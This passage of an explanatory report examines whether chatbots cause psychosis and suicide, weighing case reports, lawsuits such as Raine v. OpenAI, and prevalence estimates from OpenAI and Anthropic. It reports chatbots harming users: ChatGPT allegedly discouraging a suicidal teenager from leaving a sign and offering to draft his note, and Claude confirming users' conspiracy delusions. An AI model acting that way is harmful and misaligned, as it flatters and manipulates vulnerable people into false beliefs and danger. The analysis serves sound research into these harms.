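In the Danish data, the 11 patients with delusions are 0.02% of those screened. This may not be better support, because both studies relied on doctors' notes, and a similar result could just mean that doctors in both places seldom ask.

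### Cause or content?

The 28 Vanderbilt patients whose delusions featured AI without any documented chatbot use fit a pattern psychiatrists have long known. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving special messages from the radio, and later the television. They regard "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in a new form. On this view, people who are becoming psychotic build their delusions from whatever surrounds them, which now includes chatbots.

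If chatbots supplied only the content of a delusion, the same people would have fallen ill without them, at the same time and for as long, but with different beliefs. Carlbring and Andersson do not go that far, arguing that a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer, and that this makes it easier for the technology to collude with a delusion.

Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on the man who had taken drugs, puts more weight on this difference. He said in a podcast, reported on by Pharmaceutical Technology, that people once had delusions about technology and are now, for the first time, having delusions with it. He also thinks the themes mirror long-standing types of delusion, which the chatbots' responses then shape and reinforce, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. He, Augustin and Pollak treat the change from "about" to "with" as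 a working hypothesis, and leave open whether it is a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

Østergaard makes the strongest claim about causation. He warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In Aarhus University's article *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his personal opinion was uninteresting and researchers had to test the hypothesis. He wants clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how chatbots affect volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity.

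He also agrees with the Danish student, who is convinced that he would never have fallen ill without ChatGPT. The student's history makes this more plausible than it would be for the other patients. But neither the student nor his doctors could observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, and the student came forward about six months after leaving hospital, having read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions.

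The case reports give good reason to think that chatbots do more than supply the content of delusions. Unlike a radio broadcast, their replies included a personal argument that a patient was not manic and advice against a drug that a doctor had just prescribed. It is uncertain how much these replies changed the course of anyone's illness, and harder still to show that a chatbot made a healthy person ill. Pierre and colleagues point out that people who seem to have become psychotic without warning may have had earlier problems that only a careful history would reveal. Such a history could lead a doctor to reclassify the chatbot from a catalyst of the illness to an amplifier of existing problems.

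The distinction between an amplifier and a cause may also matter less than it seems. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing predisposition. A highly vulnerable person needs little stress to become ill, and a chatbot could be one of several sources of it. Suppose Ms. A would have had strange thoughts about her brother that night anyway, but would have fallen asleep and recovered if ChatGPT had refused to discuss him. ChatGPT would then have amplified her symptoms and also been a cause of her admission to hospital.

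## What can transcripts from lawsuits prove?

Courts also accept that a harm can have more than one cause. Under California law, which governs many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's product or conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only factor, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury therefore has to answer the same counterfactual question as a psychiatrist. The jury may have better evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its data and make witnesses answer under oath.

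Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, on 1 December 2026. It was still unsettled whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Most of the chat excerpts the public has read from these cases are still those that one side or the other chose to file.

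### How a chat gets into a case

Families often supply the chats in a case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices. But after a 15-year-old in Lebanon died in April 2026, the security forces began examining his devices, and his family told reporters that they had no information for three months.

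The family's lawyers then quote passages in the complaint, the public document that opens a lawsuit. The company can answer with passages of its own and file the transcripts under seal, so that only the court and the parties can read them. Each side can later demand records from the other in a stage called discovery, and plaintiffs can use it to get material that was never on the user's phone, such as internal safety flags.

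A quotation in a complaint is part of an allegation that no court has yet tested. Press releases tend to present such allegations as proven. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents several plaintiffs, announced three new suits two days after lawyers filed them, writing that they "demonstrate" OpenAI's deliberate decision to release a dangerous product.

The number of suits can also mislead. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

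An admitted fact is one the other side accepts, so nobody has to prove it. A finding is something a judge or jury decides, and it may not be about cause. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), for example, a judge found that twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' and Allan Brooks's, were complex and suitable for joint handling. A settlement contains no finding about cause. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

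### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, describes how Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicide within months. When he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. It also told him he did not owe his parents survival, and offered to help him write them a letter.

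In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death, as a "full reading of his chat history" shows, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. According to Storyboard18, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company added that he had a history of depression and was taking medication that can worsen such thoughts. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

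On its website, OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. The objection concerns the choice of passages rather than their authenticity, and it has some force. Near the start of the amended complaint, the lawyers end one quoted reply with a full stop, but fifteen pages later they quote the same sentence continuing with a qualification. The qualification hardly helps OpenAI, because it is itself technical advice. The lawyers also date the remark about not owing his parents survival to five days before his death in one paragraph and to the day before his death in another, a discrepancy that anyone with the timestamps could quickly resolve.

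OpenAI has also been selective. It says it limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and gave the court the transcripts under seal. This protects the family's privacy, but OpenAI's argument depends on reading the transcripts in full, which the public cannot do. Even if ChatGPT did point Adam towards help more than 100 times, the replies his parents' lawyers quote still matter. It also matters when ChatGPT made the referrals and whether it went on to assist him anyway.

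Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are hardly in dispute, because his family's own lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT cannot have caused thoughts that began years before he used it, but it could still have contributed to his death, since most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide. He had lived with them for about five years, so a jury would want to know what changed in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT is one possible cause and the medication may be another, but the chats contain only what he chose to type about his treatment.

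The complaint also includes figures that the lawyers attribute to OpenAI's monitoring systems:

| Measure | Figure in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
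| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Average use per day by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

These look like company records, but the lawyers do not make clear in that passage how they obtained them. They cite scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use, so they could have run the messages from Adam's account through it themselves after his death. Scores obtained that way would show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the danger, but not that the tool had flagged these messages at the time or that anybody at OpenAI had seen the flags. Dated internal records, which the family can demand in discovery, would be much better evidence.

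The counts are also easy to misread. ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but a reply that recommends a suicide hotline counts as a mention, and ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer. In Brooks's log, it wrote more than ten words for each of his. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of 377, scored 50% or less, so some were probably false alarms. But a photograph from Adam's last night, which the lawyers treat as an obvious warning, scored 0%. That score supports their claim that the safeguards were poor but weakens their claim that OpenAI's systems had recognized the crisis.

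The lawyers connect Adam's decline to a change in OpenAI's rules on 12 February 2025, which they say loosened the restrictions on discussing suicide. Messages with self-harm language increased tenfold afterwards. But his total use also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so the share of his conversations involving self-harm may have stayed roughly the same. The rule change could have led him to use ChatGPT more, or he could have used it more because he was getting worse. OpenAI could check whether other users' conversations about suicide also became longer or more frequent after 12 February.

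The Raines opposed joining their case to the others, while OpenAI supported the move. The judge granted the petition to join them in February 2026 and paused all twelve cases until they had a trial judge. As of December 2026, the coordinated litigation was still under way, and no jury had decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

### Cases with other kinds of gap

An older case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, did not settle the question of cause either. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and that its output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia,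 says Conway also kept the company's two founders in the case.

On a motion to dismiss like this one, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not have to decide how the chats had affected the boy. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before a jury could consider the question.

Seven of the suits against OpenAI date from November 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project brought them for six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that four of the seven had died by suicide. Brooks is one of the three survivors. The claims include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which are crimes, but the suits are civil, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. All seven suits joined the coordinated proceeding and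 were still pending in December 2026.

In their petition for coordination, the lawyers stressed that the cases involve the same product and even the same version. That is a good reason to share discovery but weak evidence that the product caused the harm. The lawyers themselves say ChatGPT is by far the most used chatbot, so one would expect most clients of a firm that looks for people harmed by chatbots to have used it.

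The killing of Suzanne Adams raises a different problem because the chats belonged to her son, who killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune reported that December. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full chat history. Much of what the public has seen comes from videos the son posted of his conversations, so he chose the excerpts while delusional. They can show that ChatGPT sent a particular reply, but not that it never told him to see a doctor, because it could have done so in a part he did not post.

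The son's estate has also sued in federal court, blaming ChatGPT. OpenAI failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit by Adams's estate is part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The two estates represent the killer and his victim, but both benefit if a jury blames the chatbot, so their agreement that it was to blame is not independent confirmation.

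### From a transcript to a legal cause

To win damages for an injury, plaintiffs normally need to prove both general causation (chatbots can cause this kind of harm) and specific causation (this chatbot caused the harm in this case). If ChatGPT counts as a product, plaintiffs could claim strict liability without proving that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out product liability claims altogether.

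Experts usually have to supply the evidence of general causation. Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and California judges can exclude speculative opinions. The lawyers in the coordinated cases could assert in their petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but an expert who testifies to this will have to explain which studies support it. A psychiatrist could more easily testify to what a transcript suggests about one user's state of mind, although the other side may find a psychiatrist who disagrees. Vasan already disagrees with Brooks's therapist about whether Brooks was psychotic.

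For specific causation, some courts rely on the relative risk (RR). Suppose that N people use a chatbot heavily and that each would have had a risk r of falling ill without it. Then r × N of them would have fallen ill anyway, but RR × r × N actually do. The difference, (RR − 1) × r × N, is the number of extra cases. Dividing this by the total number of cases gives the chance that the exposure caused a randomly chosen one:

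probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The standard of proof in most civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%, which the formula gives only when the relative risk is above two. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law in 1995, in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, a case about whether the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The families lost because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts accept a lower relative risk if evidence about the individual makes other causes unlikely.

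A transcript cannot show the relative risk. Two of the invented towns had the same 20 logs, but the relative risk was 10 in one and 1 in the other. The probability that heavy chatbot use caused a given case would therefore be 90% in the first town and zero in the second, even though a lawyer in either could read the jury the same messages.

Even a well-measured relative risk might not apply to the plaintiff. Suppose the yearly risk of some harm is 1 in 100,000 for most people and 20 in 100,000 for people with a history of it. A chatbot might add the same amount to everyone's risk, or multiply everyone's risk by the same factor. The figures below are invented.

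| Effect of the chatbot | Probability of causation, no earlier history | Probability of causation, earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 in 100,000 to the risk | 67% | 9% |
| Triples the risk | 67% | 67% |

OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts has a gap, because nobody knows whether chatbots come closer to adding a fixed amount of risk or to multiplying the risk a person already has. If they add a fixed amount, his history makes it much less likely that ChatGPT caused his death. If they multiply risk, his history doesn't change that likelihood, and ChatGPT would be most dangerous to people like him.

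The formula can also miss harm that a chatbot brings forward. If ChatGPT triggered manic episodes a few months before they would have occurred anyway, heavy users might have no more episodes over several years than other people. The relative risk would be about 1 and the calculated probability of causation about zero, even though ChatGPT had caused those episodes to happen early.

The plaintiffs mostly claim that ChatGPT had a defective design, so the relevant comparison is often with a safer chatbot rather than with no chatbot. Replaying a transcript to other models, as Moore and colleagues did with donated logs, can show that a safer reply was possible, but not that it would have saved the user.

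### What the company knew

Transcripts are more useful for judging foreseeability, meaning whether a company should have anticipated the harm. They show what the user disclosed and how the product replied. Internal records can also show whether a safety system detected the problem and whether an employee looked at the case.

Seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, depend heavily on chat records. The families allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public. If they can prove that OpenAI flagged the account, they will have good evidence that the company had some warning. They would still need evidence beyond the chats to show that a report would have reached the right people and that those people could have prevented the attack. In a suit over a shooting at Florida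 State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A claim that the company failed to warn its users also depends on a counterfactual. The father of the boy in Lebanon told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. A transcript might show whether the boy took other warnings seriously, but it is weak evidence of what he would have done if warned before his first message.

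The eight states have an easier task in one respect, because their main claim is that OpenAI misled the public by calling its products safe. A state can often win such a claim without proving that the product made any particular person ill. A few authentic transcripts in which ChatGPT encourages a suicidal user would be direct evidence against a promise that it does not do so. The states would need a much broader sample of chats to show how often it does.

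### Who gets to read the logs

A copyright dispute has already produced a sample of that kind. Publishers and authors suing OpenAI asked for ordinary users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a one-percent sample, excluding temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. She rejected the company's objections about privacy and the burden of producing the logs.

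Plaintiffs in the harm cases could ask for a similar random sample of chats. Experts could then apply the same codebook to the sample and to the plaintiffs' logs to estimate how unusual the plaintiffs' conversations were. This would supply the base rate missing from the donated logs. It would not show how often users were harmed, because a sample of chats does not include what happened to the users afterwards. The sample would also lack deleted chats, which could matter because people may be especially likely to delete conversations about suicide or delusions.

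Researchers would not automatically get to see transcripts disclosed in a lawsuit. Courts often restrict such material to the parties and their experts, and a settlement can end a case before the important parts become public. Evidence can also be deleted before anyone sues. For several months in 2025, another order in the copyright litigation required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, but families cannot rely on an unrelated lawsuit to preserve the chats they need.

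Access is harder still when the person seeking the chats is not the user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order was meant to protect her while the case continued and did not decide whether her allegation was true. She has an obvious interest in what he wrote about her, but he also has an interest in keeping his other conversations private.

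A bankrupt company's chat logs can be put up for sale. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that user data would go to the winning bidder, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needed court approval. The users never agreed to donate their messages, so the attorneys general had good reason to object. But if the company deletes the minors' chats after the sale, families who have not yet sued could lose their best evidence of what its chatbots told their children. A court could avoid this by keeping the chats out of the sale and ordering someone to preserve them under seal.

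## How common are these harms?

The 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study supplied 391,562 messages. This is a large sample of how chatbots talked to those users, but it can't show what proportion of all users come to harm, since it covers only 19 people, all chosen because they had already been harmed. Collecting more messages from the same people would not change that.

Dividing a larger collection of reports by the number of users doesn't give a reliable rate either. Morrin and colleagues found delusions clearly present in 102 reports, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The result, about one in ten million, mostly reflects how few people knew about a support group's web form and chose to fill it in. To estimate a rate, researchers have to look for cases in the same population they divide by. Hospital records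 allow this, so *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) could describe the Vanderbilt cases as rare. But those records miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Only the companies can search all of their users' conversations.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave percentage estimates for three kinds of warning sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

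| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

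These are still the figures people cite. OpenAI warned that they might change materially, and Platformer hoped for an update within a year. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports better test scores and no new estimate of prevalence, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study from November, still cites the 0.15% for suicidal planning. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, an investment research site. The percentages have probably changed, because both the models and the people using them have, but at the old rate 840,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

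The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because even people in crisis send many ordinary messages. If users with signs of psychosis or mania write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they write ten times as much, it is about one in 70. Quoting 0.01% as the proportion of people affected understates it sevenfold. For suicide, the two columns also count different things, because the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

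The time period matters just as much. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would also be 0.07%. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 3.6%. The true yearly share must lie between the two, but OpenAI did not publish it. This makes its data hard to compare with ordinary health statistics. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year, one country, one age group and thoughts rather than plans, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

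It is also unclear how many AI-associated delusions the 0.07% includes. OpenAI's labelling guidelines treat isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and the published figure is for emergencies. Someone like Allan Brooks, who held one grand false belief but continued to function, might not have been counted.

None of the three estimates measures harm done by ChatGPT, because OpenAI counted these signs whatever their cause. To estimate how often ChatGPT makes things worse, researchers would at least need to know how often it replies badly to these users. OpenAI said only that replies that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update to GPT-5. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference when over half a million people are affected each week. OpenAI did publish absolute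 failure rates for its tests, but it chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the rates do not represent ordinary use.

### When half the alarms are false

OpenAI cautions that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal. Suppose, for example, that 500 of a million users (0.05%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. An automated classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.95% of everyone else (its specificity).

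| | Real signs | No real signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 999,000 | 999,050 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 2,000 unaffected users, but there are so many unaffected users that they make up 53% of the people it flags. A company that reported the flagged share would publish 0.095%, almost double the true figure. OpenAI similarly notes in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

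If the error rates are known, the true share can be worked out from the flagged one:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate here is 100% minus the specificity. Very different realities could lie behind a flagged share of 0.07%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 0.07% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.93% | 0% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.02% |
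| 90% | 99.99% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.12% |

OpenAI may have corrected its estimates in this way before publishing them, but it doesn't say so in the post or give the classifier's error rates. It does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but this doesn't show how reliably anyone can recognize psychosis in a chat.

Counting users is harder than counting messages, because every message is another chance for a false alarm. The annotator that Moore and colleagues used on the donated logs wrongly flagged about one user message in 4,000 as violent. Suppose OpenAI's classifier were equally accurate and a single flagged message were enough to count a user. A healthy person who sent 100 messages a week would then have a 2.5% chance of being wrongly flagged each week, about 35 times the 0.07% figure. Keeping that chance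 to 0.05% would require no more than one false alarm per 200,000 messages. OpenAI may well require more evidence than one message. If it doesn't, heavy users will look more disturbed than light users partly because they write more.

### The definition can matter more than the classifier

Prevalence estimates can vary widely depending on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset. They found that 0.21% of the conversations involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way.

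They also checked the classifier against human reviewers on 370 conversations. Its sensitivity was 87%, its specificity was 95%, and a third of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. These error rates can't simply be applied to the 4.90%, because a specificity of 95% would produce about 31,000 false alarms in a dataset of this size, more than all the conversations counted under the broad definition. The check probably used a different threshold from the final count. Still, the human reviewers initially disagreed about 6% of the conversations, and a conversation about mental health is much easier to recognize than the early signs of mania.

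Surveys vary even more. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports putting the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health support at anywhere from 3% to 70%. Their own estimate is 27%, which they say is confounded by inconsistent definitions and data sources. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis in which only 1.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both figures could be right, because one counts people and the other counts conversations. If someone discusses a divorce with ChatGPT once and asks for recipes 50 times, they count toward the 27%, but only one of their 51 conversations counts toward the 1.9%.

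### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured conversations rather than users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people towards false beliefs, or towards judgments and actions that conflict with their own values. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe.

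The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which counts as severe if the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. In some of them, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that their families or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

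Sharma and colleagues also searched for "actualized" distortion, where the user appears to have adopted the false belief. They found it in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Typical signs were users thanking Claude for opening their eyes or saying they had acted on the belief. Some reported ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or losing money, and most still believed what they had been told. This is closer to a measure of harm than anything in OpenAI's post, although it depends on what users chose to write, and nobody checked whether the events had happened. The search also covered conversations rated moderate, so dividing the 720 by the 1,140 severe cases does not give the share of severe cases that ended in a false belief.

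OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar by coincidence and don't confirm each other. OpenAI counted people over a week, while Anthropic counted conversations, and they used different criteria. A man with psychosis who gets a careful reply counts towards OpenAI's figure but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure could include a conversation in which Claude assures a healthy woman, on no evidence, that a colleague is secretly in love with her, even if she would not count towards OpenAI's.

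A count of conversations can't easily be converted into a count of people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. These could involve 76,000 people with one conversation each or 7,600 people with ten. When Anthropic filtered a later sample of a million conversations for unique users, only about 639,000 remained. Counting conversations also doesn't account for their length, so a three-week delusional spiral in a single thread counts the same as a request to fix a cover letter.

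The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of the total. A product that people use mostly for companionship would probably have a much higher overall rate, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

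Sharma and colleagues call the 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never return to the chat to say so. The screening step also missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. But false alarms raise the figure, and the study has little evidence on how common they were. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched those ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, so it doesn't show how reliably the model separated the two, and the 0.076% depends on where the line between them falls.

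Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure errors this rare. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier raises no false alarms in *n* unaffected conversations, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate was below 0.048%, someone would have to read more than 6,000 unaffected conversations without finding a false alarm. For actualized distortion, the researchers adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases during their search for those examples. This is a good argument against a false alarm rate of 1%, but they could easily have overlooked a rate of 0.02%, which would account for about two fifths of the cases they reported. The 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% covers only the chance variation in which conversations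 were sampled, not the uncertainty about false alarms.

The rate may also change over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude caused this. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with actualized reality distortion more often than to the average conversation, so a company that relied on complaints would miss many of these cases.

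### Illness that would have happened anyway

Published incidence rates give a rough idea of how many ChatGPT users would develop psychosis every year even if chatbots had no effect. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of how often adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. They arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. If those people stayed with it for a year, the expected number of new cases would be:

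900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 240,000

This comes to about 4,600 a week. With 1.2 billion users, the yearly total would be about 320,000.

The calculation assumes that ChatGPT's users fall ill at the same rate as the people in those studies, which is doubtful. Jongsma and colleagues covered ages 18 to 64, and 79% of the studies they found were European, while ChatGPT has users worldwide, including some under 18. Young people have a higher risk of psychosis, so the true number could be larger if users are younger than average. It could be smaller if people who are becoming ill are less likely to use a chatbot. Even without these differences, the 95% confidence interval of the pooled rate gives a range of 198,000 to 285,000 cases, and the individual studies differed so much that Jongsma and colleagues emphasized the variation more than the average.

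Suppose 1% of users talk to ChatGPT for hours every day. Even if chatbots had no effect, roughly 2,400 of these heavy users would develop a psychotic disorder each year, 13 times the number of reports in Morrin and colleagues' collection. Some of them would have long, strange chat logs. A few hundred such cases are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

The calculation isn't evidence that chatbots have no effect, either. If ChatGPT raised the incidence among its users by 10%, it would cause 24,000 extra cases a year. That would be a major public health harm, but it is well within the uncertainty about the background rate. The calculation also covers only psychotic disorders that such studies would count. There is no comparable background rate for people who, like Brooks, spend three weeks convinced of a false discovery and then give it up.

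At 900 million users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% comes to 630,000 people a week. At the background rate, new cases of psychosis would account for only a small part of this. Even if every new patient showed signs in their chats for ten weeks, that would be about 46,000 people in any given week, or 7% of the total. The others could be people with a long-standing illness, people with mania but no psychosis, people who never see a doctor, false alarms, or people whom ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI's estimate does not separate these groups.

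### What the companies could see

Company data include people missing from donated logs, such as heavy users who are fine, users who still believe their delusions, and users who have died. Outside researchers can't draw a random sample from all of them. But the company decides what to look for, and when. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team at first searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not self-harm or psychological distress. There are therefore no published estimates to compare with the October 2025 ones from that spring, when OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, so no one can tell from the October figures whether more users showed signs of psychosis in those weeks.

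OpenAI also has a lot to lose from a high estimate, with dozens of lawsuits pending. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's log, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's post advertised the 65% to 80% improvement. The prevalence figures are harder to dismiss as public relations, because no company gains much from announcing that over a million of its users a week may be planning suicide. Selective publication is probably the bigger danger. OpenAI released the percentage by which bad replies had fallen but not how common they were. Platform-wide averages can also hide a problem. OpenAI's own study of heavy users found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group.

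Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest, since two of the study's four authors worked there when they wrote it, but it published far more of its method. Other companies or researchers could apply its prompts and rating scales to their own data, and the paper includes the results of its accuracy checks, though they are weak. Outsiders still can't examine the 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic's staff didn't read them either, because the analysis was designed to protect users' privacy, and the human checks used conversations that people had submitted as feedback. A better check would require clinicians to read a random sample of private chats, including thousands that no classifier had flagged, and many users would reasonably object to that.

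OpenAI could produce useful counts without sharing any conversations. Since an update in May 2026, ChatGPT has kept short, temporary notes when a user shows signs of serious risk, so that it can recognize danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI could use such notes to count how many people first showed signs of suicidal intent after weeks of ordinary use, and how many showed them from the start.

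## Does heavier use do more harm?

Even with such counts, OpenAI could not tell whether the weeks of ordinary use had contributed to the crisis. Researchers can look for a contribution by checking whether people who use chatbots more also come to more harm, but they first have to decide what counts as heavier use.

### Minutes, messages or kinds of reply

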